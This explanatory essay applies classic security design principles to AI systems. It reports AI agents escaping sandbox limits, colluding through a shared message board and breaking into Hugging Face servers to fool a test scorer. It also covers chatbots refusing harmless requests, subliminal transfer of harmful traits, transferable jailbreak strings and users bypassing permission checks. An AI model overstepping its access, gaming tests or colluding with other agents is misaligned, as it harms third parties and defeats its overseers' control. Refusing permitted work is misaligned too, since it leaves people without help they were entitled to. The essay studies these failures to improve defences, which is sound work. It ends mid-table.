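The two-person rule guards against a crew member who acts alone, but not against a bad order. A US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. The crew check only that the order is genuine, so both members may correctly turn their keys even if the order is a mistake.

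The United States, Britain and France jointly committed in 2022 to keep people in control of such decisions. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements rule out a machine that decides alone, but they don't ensure that the person deciding has any information besides what the machine provides.

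In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. He could act as a second key because his reason for doubt did not come from the satellites.

AI companies use two-person rules to protect model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. OpenAI said in 2024 that employees needed approval from more than one person to access the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic announced two-party authorization for access to model weights as part of the stronger security it introduced with Claude Opus 4.

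A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. The 38 kinds of attack it lists include bribing or extorting employees and getting a spy hired. Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights is a good defence against one corrupt employee. But the servers that answer users' questions also need the weights, and two people can't approve every use, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in those servers may not need anyone's approval.

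### A person who defers to the machine

Many companies pair an AI system that recommends actions with a person who approves them. Suppose the system wrongly recommends approving 1 percent of bad payments. A bookkeeper approves 90 percent of its recommendations without checking and errs on 1 percent of the rest. Together they let through about 0.9 percent of bad payments, which is hardly better than the system alone.

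Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Even for the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

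Training does not completely solve the problem either. In a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half the doctors received ChatGPT's unaltered advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85 percent in the first group and 73 percent in the second. The trial was small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients.

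Adding a second person may not help if both people rely on the same machine. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested this in a simulated cockpit. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation had not reported, and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it.

Many participants in these experiments did reject bad advice, so human approval still has value. The results suggest that the person approving needs a separate source of information and a reason to look at it. The company could ask the bookkeeper to find the purchase order and enter the amount owed before he sees the assistant's figure, and the payment service would then compare the two. This takes longer than clicking "approve", and people who receive too many requests will look for shortcuts, so it is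 practical only for the larger payments.

### When a second model is a second key

AI companies now use their models to review code that the same models wrote. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (Clinton) calls Claude the "primary creator and reviewer" of the company's code, though human engineers are responsible for final approval. At OpenAI, a model reviews every internal code change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) explains that the same Codex model both writes and reviews code.

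When Anthropic launched a code review product, InfoQ (2026) quoted a user who objected that having Claude review Claude's code "does not even meet minimum safety standard." The objection is reasonable, but a model can find many of its own mistakes if its second task differs from its first. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a test on 89 programs with provable security flaws. When asked to look for vulnerabilities, the models that had written the programs identified 70 of them as vulnerable. This figure doesn't include false alarms, so a reviewer that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89.

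Repeating the same task is much less useful. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. When one model answered a question twice, its two errors had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 between different models.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by Claude and one by a different company's model found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the advantage may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also had to discard some of the Claude results because their origin was uncertain. Even the mixed pair missed 43 percent of the errors, which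 is far too many to rely on such reviews to protect anything important.

A different model can also make things worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
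| GPT | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT reviewed Claude's work, it fixed 3 programs and broke 13. It could break them because reviewers in the experiment submitted the final program themselves, and nobody checked their changes. Under separation of privilege, the reviewer could only approve or refuse the program, and somebody else would have to approve any rewrite. A poor reviewer could still block good code but could not replace it with bad code.

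The writer must also be unable to issue or bypass the reviewer's approval. In its advice on AI review, Anthropic tells companies to require approval from the people responsible for each part of the code, and to cancel approvals if the code changes afterwards. It also says to keep those people's credentials away from agents. An agent that can log in as the approver can approve its own changes without the approver ever reviewing them.

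This makes a person the second key, provided that they actually examine the code. Before Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, only 16 percent of its code changes received substantive review comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a change that the AI reviewer flagged because it would have broken a service's login checks. The engineer said they would not have caught the problem. But an engineer who approves a change because the AI found nothing wrong is deferring to the machine, like the bookkeeper.

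A company can measure how much a second reviewer adds by planting harmless but recognisable faults in proposed changes and comparing how many get past both reviewers with how many get past the first alone. If the two numbers are nearly the same, the second reviewer catches almost nothing that the first misses.

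## Least common mechanism: shared models and shared services

If both reviewers of a change run on the same model, a fault in that model can make both fail. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism applies this concern to everything users share and depend on, because a shared part can leak information between users and has to satisfy all of them. The US government's catalogue of security controls still includes the principle. According to myctrl.tools' *SA-8(2) Least Common Mechanism*, which reproduces the entry, the principle implies that different components should avoid using the same mechanism to reach a resource.

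A foundation model is an extreme case of a shared mechanism. The privileged core of Multics served the users of one machine and did a fairly definite job. By spring 2025, about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT for tasks from homework to legal advice, and nobody could specify behavior that would satisfy them all. When Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions, the block affected students as well as anyone planning an attack. Customers who distrust a hosted model can switch to another company's, but they can't inspect or repair the one they have.

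### What two law firms might share

If two law firms on opposite sides of a case each run their own copy of the same model on their own computers, nothing one firm types can reach the other unless the developer later trains the model on both firms' documents. But the two copies will tend to misread the same contracts.

If both firms use the developer's hosted service instead, their documents also pass through the same machines, caches and logs. A flaw in any of these could expose one firm's documents to the other, and an outage would stop both firms working.

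The closest connection between the two firms' agents is a shared memory or tool. If both save notes in the same place, one can read the other's notes or leave instructions for it. This requires no flaw in the tool, which is designed to store text and return it.

### Leaks through a shared cache

Hosted services often save the intermediate results of processing a prompt. When another prompt begins with the same words, they can reuse those results and start answering sooner. If customers share this cache, one of them can guess how another's prompt begins, send the guess, and learn from an unusually fast answer that the guess was right.

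In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford measured how common it was for users to share a cache. They sent prompts to 17 companies' services and compared response times for text that should have been cached with times for new text. Seven of the services, including OpenAI's, shared a cache among different users. Several companies changed their systems after the researchers told them. The audit showed that response times could reveal whether another user had sent the same text. It did not show that anybody had stolen a prompt this way, and guessing a long private document would be difficult. Giving each customer a separate cache fixes the problem but means repeating some of the computation.

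An ordinary programming error can leak much more. In March 2023, a bug in the software that connected ChatGPT to a shared cache let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

### A preference for owls

Models can also pass preferences to each other through training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not just numbers, then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

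Harmful tendencies also passed from one model to another through numbers. The researchers trained a model to behave badly, had it generate number sequences, and removed those containing numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining sequences gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10 percent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 percent for models trained on numbers from a normal model.

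The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. It did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which started from the same parameters. The mathematics suggests why a common origin matters. Suppose that two models start with the same parameters and that a small change d gives one of them, the teacher, its trait. Let J be a matrix recording how much each output on the training data changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

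d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the data is about. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so the result could have either sign.

This result covers one small step under ideal conditions, and the experiments used simple traits and artificial data. Still, developers often train new models on the output of their older ones. If the models have a common origin, filtering the text may not stop a bad trait from spreading.

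### One attack for many models

A shared model also gives attackers a single target. An attacker can practise on a private copy of an open model, find a way around its safeguards, and then use that method against every product that runs the same weights unchanged.

Some attacks developed on one model also work on others. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues used small open models to find strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models whose parameters they could not see. The strings worked for about 87 percent of requests to GPT-3.5, roughly half of those to GPT-4 and only 2 percent of those to Claude 2. The researchers thought OpenAI's models might be more vulnerable because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

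Later results were less consistent. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Nicholas Meade, Arkil Patel and Siva Reddy tested similar strings on 13 open models and found that the strings often failed to transfer from one model to another. A company therefore has to test whether a second model withstands an attack that defeats the first.

### When everyone uses the same ranking

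Sharing can do harm even without an attack or a failure. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied firms that hire from the same applicants, each using either a common algorithm or its own human evaluator. They proved that each firm may rationally choose the algorithm because it is more accurate, yet the firms may hire worse people overall than if they had all used human evaluators.

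Suppose there are three applicants, one of them excellent, and two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each. The algorithm ranks the excellent applicant first 60 percent of the time, and a human evaluator does so 50 percent of the time. When either is wrong, the remaining possible orders are equally likely.

- If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm takes whoever came second in the same ranking. One of the firms hires the excellent applicant 60 + 20 = 80 percent of the time.
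- If the firms use separate evaluators, the second evaluator puts her above the other remaining applicant 62.5 percent of the time. One of the firms hires her 50 + 0.5 × 62.5 = 81.25 percent of the time.

But neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. If its competitor uses the algorithm, a firm has a 40 percent chance of hiring her if it uses it too and a 37.5 percent chance if it uses an evaluator. The collective loss is small in this example, and it would disappear if the algorithm were right more than 62.5 percent of the time. A shared system can be worth using despite the mistakes its users share if it is much better than the alternatives.

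Applying to another firm doesn't help a wrongly rejected applicant if every firm uses the same system. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure of this problem in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently, so a ratio of 4 means there are four times as many such people as independent failures would produce.

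In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed more of the same people. Building on the same foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Connor Toups, Bommasani and others, 2023) examined commercial systems and found that some people got wrong results from every available system, and that improving individual systems rarely made this less common.

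Sharing an algorithm can also help job applicants. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modeled a job market in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) and showed that more applicants can get their first-choice employer when firms use the same algorithm, because the firms make fewer competing offers to the same people.

A faulty update to a shared model reaches more people than any single employer's mistake. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The model had done well in automatic tests, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

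### One package service for thousands of agents

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had the same weights and shared a service and a place to store text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran agents in separate sandboxes and meant most of them to stay isolated from each other. But the agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which ran inside OpenAI's research network and fetched packages from the internet.

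According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many agents shared an Artifactory credential that let them both read and write files. On May 12, 2026, an agent that needed a missing data file left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, using Artifactory as a message board without exploiting any security flaw.

By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet through it, partly by using information from the message board. At about that time, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the board, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not learn how significant this was.

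On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws, and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The activity continued until it crashed Artifactory late on July 4. A second alert on July 5 led to a fuller investigation. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on July 7, but the agents still shared the service. On July 8 they reached the internet through it again and set up another message board that needed no credential. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the first board existed, so erasing the messages did not undo any habits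 the model had learned.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what happened next. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI systems. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

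On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to a Hugging Face account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests.

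Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents. On July 20, OpenAI linked the break-in to activity in its own network, which had triggered an alert the day before.

Impossible tasks were one cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. The attack was useless for that purpose because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to evade.

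Agents picked up goals as well as information from the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized, and it paused. It continued after another agent posted "GO". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the others. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined the attack, although some refused. All of the agents ran on copies of two models, which may partly explain why so many made the same choice.

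The shared storage connected separate tests. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to give themselves administrator access again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

### OpenAI's repairs and its critics

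OpenAI's main security lesson is that no single control is fully reliable, so each security goal needs several independent controls. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment where these agents ran. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services, and limiting network access separately at each sandbox and across the whole cluster.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and the alert on June 27 did no good because nobody stopped the test. Under the new rules, responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

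*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls the incident an ordinary isolation failure. Every agent could reach a shared component that had network access, and Horatau argues that much of what OpenAI presents as the models' capability depended on this bad design. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, also calls it a classic containment failure and says the agents used mundane techniques with unusual autonomy.

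The most useful criticism came from Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI. He told The Stack that agents did not need access to such a service, because someone outside the sandbox could put the packages they request in a read-only location. This would have removed both the original message board and the route to the internet, but it would also have slowed down any agent that needed an unexpected package. Experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) go further and think that tests of the most capable models may need environments with no outside connection.

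Others think that better isolation misses the larger problem. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI treats its problem as mostly prosaic when it is not. OpenAI has since moved some way towards this view. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue and now attributes it to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

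Both diagnoses are plausible. Better-trained agents might have stopped when they found that their tasks were impossible, and better isolation would have contained many of those that didn't. But developers can't reliably predict what a new model will do, while they can see in advance that a thousand agents can write to the same place.

### The case for sharing

Sharing less also has drawbacks. Suppose 100 companies each run their own model, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of a serious compromise. If the compromises are independent, about five companies suffer one in an average year, and more than 20 almost never do. Now suppose all 100 use one well-defended model with a 1 percent chance of compromise per year. The average falls to one company per year, but in one year out of 100, all of them are compromised. Sharing is better if the total damage is the sum of the damage to each company,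 but possibly worse if the companies are hospitals that would otherwise take each other's patients. The shared model is also a more valuable target, so its risk may rise above 1 percent.

Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider made a related argument about ordinary software in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). When many people use the same system, experts can work out one safe configuration for all of them. Uniformity therefore protects against attacks that exploit bad settings, though it makes flaws in the software itself more dangerous.

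Central control also makes repairs faster. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update without asking each user to install anything, and Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 for everyone after Amazon's researchers found a gap. Developers can't do this for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that safety advocates worry particularly about open models because users can sometimes remove their safeguards.

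Hugging Face's investigation supports the opposite side. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM 5.2, an open model they could run on their own computers. Safeguards designed for every customer had blocked one with an urgent and legitimate need, which is the difficulty Saltzer and Schroeder predicted for shared mechanisms. Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

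A company can get many of the benefits of sharing by running all its agents on one well-defended model while giving each agent its own memory, credential and read-only copy of the packages it needs. This uses more storage and takes more work to administer, but the developer can still fix the model for everyone. For work that must continue despite an outage or a refusal, the company can keep a second model ready, as long as it has tested that model on the same work.

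## Psychological acceptability: approval prompts, refusals and users who go around them

Hugging Face's staff switched to an open model because the safeguards on hosted models stopped them from doing their jobs. Psychological acceptability, the last of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, addresses this problem. If protection gets in the way of ordinary work or confuses users, they will make mistakes with it or go around it.

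Psychological acceptability means that protection should be easy enough for users to apply it "routinely and automatically", and that it should match their own picture of what they want to protect. A mechanism can meet one requirement and fail the other. Employees understand a slow lock on an office door, but they prop the door open to avoid the delay. A photo app with a single "private" button is easy to use, but if the button hides photos from strangers and not from colleagues, some people will share photos they meant to hide.

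The second part is easy to forget. Zhang and colleagues treated the principle as a matter of convenience when they applied it to AgentSandbox, and had the system work out its own rules for sharing data. This saves users effort, but users who never see the rules can't tell whether the rules protect what they care about.

### Passwords, encryption and warnings

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) studied why employees break password rules. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from a technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down in some form, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he had to write his password down because he was forced to change it every month.

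Some of the rules also conflicted with the way people worked. Employees at the technology company wanted to share one password for team work, but the company gave each of them a separate one. The construction company required group passwords even for personal information such as email. Adams and Sasse blamed much of the bad behavior on security departments that neither explained the threats nor learned how people did their jobs. They found that most users cared about security when they could see a reason for it.

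Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested PGP 5.0, an email encryption program with an attractive graphical interface. Each user has a public key, which other people use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key, which they use to read those messages. According to Kafura's summary in *Usability Studies* (2009), twelve people who knew email but not security had 90 minutes to send confidential campaign information to five others. Only a third succeeded, and a quarter accidentally sent the information unencrypted.

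Kafura traces their difficulties to a poor understanding of how the keys work. The programmer Paul Frazee quotes results in which one participant who sent the secret unencrypted seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically. Twelve people is a small sample, but later programs did no better. SC Media's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study* describes a test of the newer program Mailvelope in which only one of 10 pairs communicated securely.

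Warnings also fail because people stop noticing them. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson, Brock Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning. It dropped less when the warning's appearance changed.

People don't ignore every warning, however. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate, which often appear when nothing is wrong. Firefox users continued past only a third of certificate warnings, possibly in part because Firefox could remember an exception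 and not repeat the warning. These results suggest that people can learn to ignore a warning because it is usually wrong, as well as because they see it often.

### Asking before every command

Coding agents ask for approval much more often than browsers show warnings. Claude Code originally asked before nearly every command that could change something. Saltzer and Schroeder used "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives them an opportunity to judge whether the access is needed. An approval prompt is a prescript, and it works only if someone makes that judgment.

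Most users approve almost every command they are asked about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93 percent, and in August 2026 Anthropic reported 97 percent. Most commands are harmless, so these figures don't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of all commands.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported in August. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

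Fatigue explains part of this. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Even early on, though, they approved about five out of six, so shorter sessions would not solve the problem. People may be more careful with their own projects than with a stranger's test environment, although the testers, unlike most users, knew that somebody was evaluating their work.

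People are also less likely to approve commands individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

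Anthropic suggests, plausibly, that experienced users have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. This works well for code edits, which a programmer can reverse, but badly for actions that do their damage at once, such as deleting a database, because the user can interrupt only after the agent has acted. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, though Claude classified the actions and the company could not check the underlying data by hand.

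### Sandboxes and automatic review

Designers can reduce the number of prompts by limiting what the agent can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code's commands. The user decides once which folders and servers the agent may reach, and within those limits it rarely has to ask. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent, which makes users less likely to reach the point at which the testers refused almost nothing. However, sandboxes take work to maintain, since users have to configure access to each new server or tool.

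Alternatively, software can answer the prompts. Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It works as follows:

1. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without review, since the programmer can inspect and reverse the edits.
2. A classifier reviews most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for its action, and hidden instructions in a web page don't reach the classifier directly.
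3. The classifier first gives a quick verdict. If that verdict is to block the action, it reasons about the case at more length and decides again.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user.

In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees, the quick verdict wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the second look reduced this to 0.4 percent. But in tests on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the second look raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6 to 17 percent.

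At an error rate of 0.4 percent, a long session with 200 reviewed actions has about a 55 percent chance of at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.996^200), assuming the errors are independent. Users can tolerate this because the agent usually finds another way without interrupting them. If each error stopped the work, many users would probably turn the classifier off.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943, so a second approval adds very little when the person giving it is clicking through prompts. If the testers and auto mode had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, rather than six.

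Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation, but points out that it still misses 11 percent, which is a high failure rate for anything irreversible. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without supervision. Its other evidence is less convincing than the experiment. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may do different work.

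Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. This result is mostly due to the models themselves, since only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against its latest models without auto mode. The attackers had also prepared their attacks against an older model.

### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

A refusal gives the user no prompt to click through, so the only ways past it are to persuade the model or use something else. Chatbot refusals work much like a denylist, but chatbots also refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

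*XSTest* (2023), by Paul Röttger, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, tested models on 250 harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, fully refused 38 percent of them and partly refused another 22 percent. GPT-4 fully refused about 6 percent. *OR-Bench* (2024), by Justin Cui and colleagues, tested more than 20 models on a much larger set of requests. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9.

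These models are old, and the researchers chose requests that were likely to cause mistakes, so the figures overstate how often ordinary users met a wrong refusal. The trade-off can also be improved. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes filters that reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent in automated tests. An earlier version had refused too many harmless questions to be practical, but this one increased refusals in real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points. That is still 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations, and they probably fall more often on people such as nurses, security engineers and novelists, who have more reason than most to ask about poisons and break-ins.

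Agents refuse harmless requests too. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, asked ChatGPT to send an email whose text imitated a prompt injection but was harmless. ChatGPT refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks.

### What people do when a safeguard blocks them

Permission settings provide the clearest measurements of circumvention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that some developers were disabling permission checks entirely. Anthropic's figures show how common such behavior had become by the summer of 2026:

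- A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions.
- 62 percent of users had at some time used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Most of these rules were very broad, such as permission to run any Python program.

Researchers know less about what people do after a chatbot refuses, though some certainly rephrase their requests. *"Do Anything Now"* (Xinyue Shen, Zeyuan Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,405 prompts, collected from websites and online communities, that people had written over a year to get around chatbots' safeguards. It identifies 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The collection can't show how many of these people wanted something harmful and how many were curious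 or annoyed. It also doesn't count the people, presumably far more numerous, who just added a phrase like "for a novel" and tried again.

Other people switch models, as Hugging Face's staff did. This can leave everyone less safe, because a user who switches to a less restricted model for one harmless question may keep using it for the rest of their work.

Employees also use AI tools that their employers haven't approved. Software AG surveyed 6,000 office workers in 2024 and found that half used AI tools their employer hadn't provided. Of all those surveyed, 46 percent said they would keep using such tools even if their employer banned them. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries, and almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that broke their company's policies, such as putting confidential information into public tools.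 People may understate behavior that could get them into trouble, so the true figures could be higher.

### When circumvention is the user's fault

One way to decide who is at fault when a user goes around a safeguard is to ask whether an honest person could have done the job without doing so. The Hugging Face investigators could not have analysed the attack with models that refused to read it, so the safeguard was at fault. An employee would be at fault if he had an approved assistant that could do the same work, knew why the company required it, and still pasted customers' records into a personal account because he preferred another product's style.

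About a third of Software AG's respondents said they used their own tools because their IT department didn't offer what they needed, and about half said they preferred their independence. A ban would only make the first group hide what they were doing, while some of the second group would probably switch to a good approved tool.

The number of people who circumvent a safeguard can also help show whether it is in the right place. A manager can talk to the one programmer in 100 who turns off permission checks, but when 62 percent have turned some of them off, the designers should assume that the checks are in the wrong place. Gusto, a payroll company, reached this conclusion when approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks, and adopted auto mode instead.

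People can have a legitimate reason to work around a bad safeguard, but the workaround may still be unsafe. For example, a programmer might let his agent run any Python program so that it can run his tests, but an attacker who deceives the agent can use the same permission to steal his passwords. Designers therefore need to find out what people were trying to do and provide a narrower way to do it, such as permission to run the project's tests in a sandbox without network access.

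### Plain language and what gets enforced

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users make errors when they have to translate their protection needs into a "radically different specification language". Language models seem to spare users that translation, since a bookkeeper can write "don't pay anyone we don't know". Six of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed let users write permissions in everyday language like this. Another five predict the permissions from the user's request and its context, so the user doesn't have to state any.

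But software can't enforce the bookkeeper's sentence directly. A model first has to interpret it, for example by deciding whether the company still "knows" a regular supplier whose bank account changed yesterday.

Users of older rule languages had to translate their intentions into rules themselves, and could see that this was difficult. A plain-language interface shows users their own sentence, which looks correct, while the software enforces something slightly different. They may make fewer errors in writing the rule, but they are less likely to notice the ones that remain.

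In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of a project's code. The agent deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on his own computer. Anthropic now instructs auto mode's classifier to interpret such requests narrowly and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. But the classifier makes similar mistakes. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, "Clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed code change, but it doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

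Buttons and labels can mislead people in the same way. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents and found several settings that did not do what they appeared to do. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation and its account of past vulnerabilities provide two more examples.

| What the user sees | What the user might assume | What happened |
|---|---|---|
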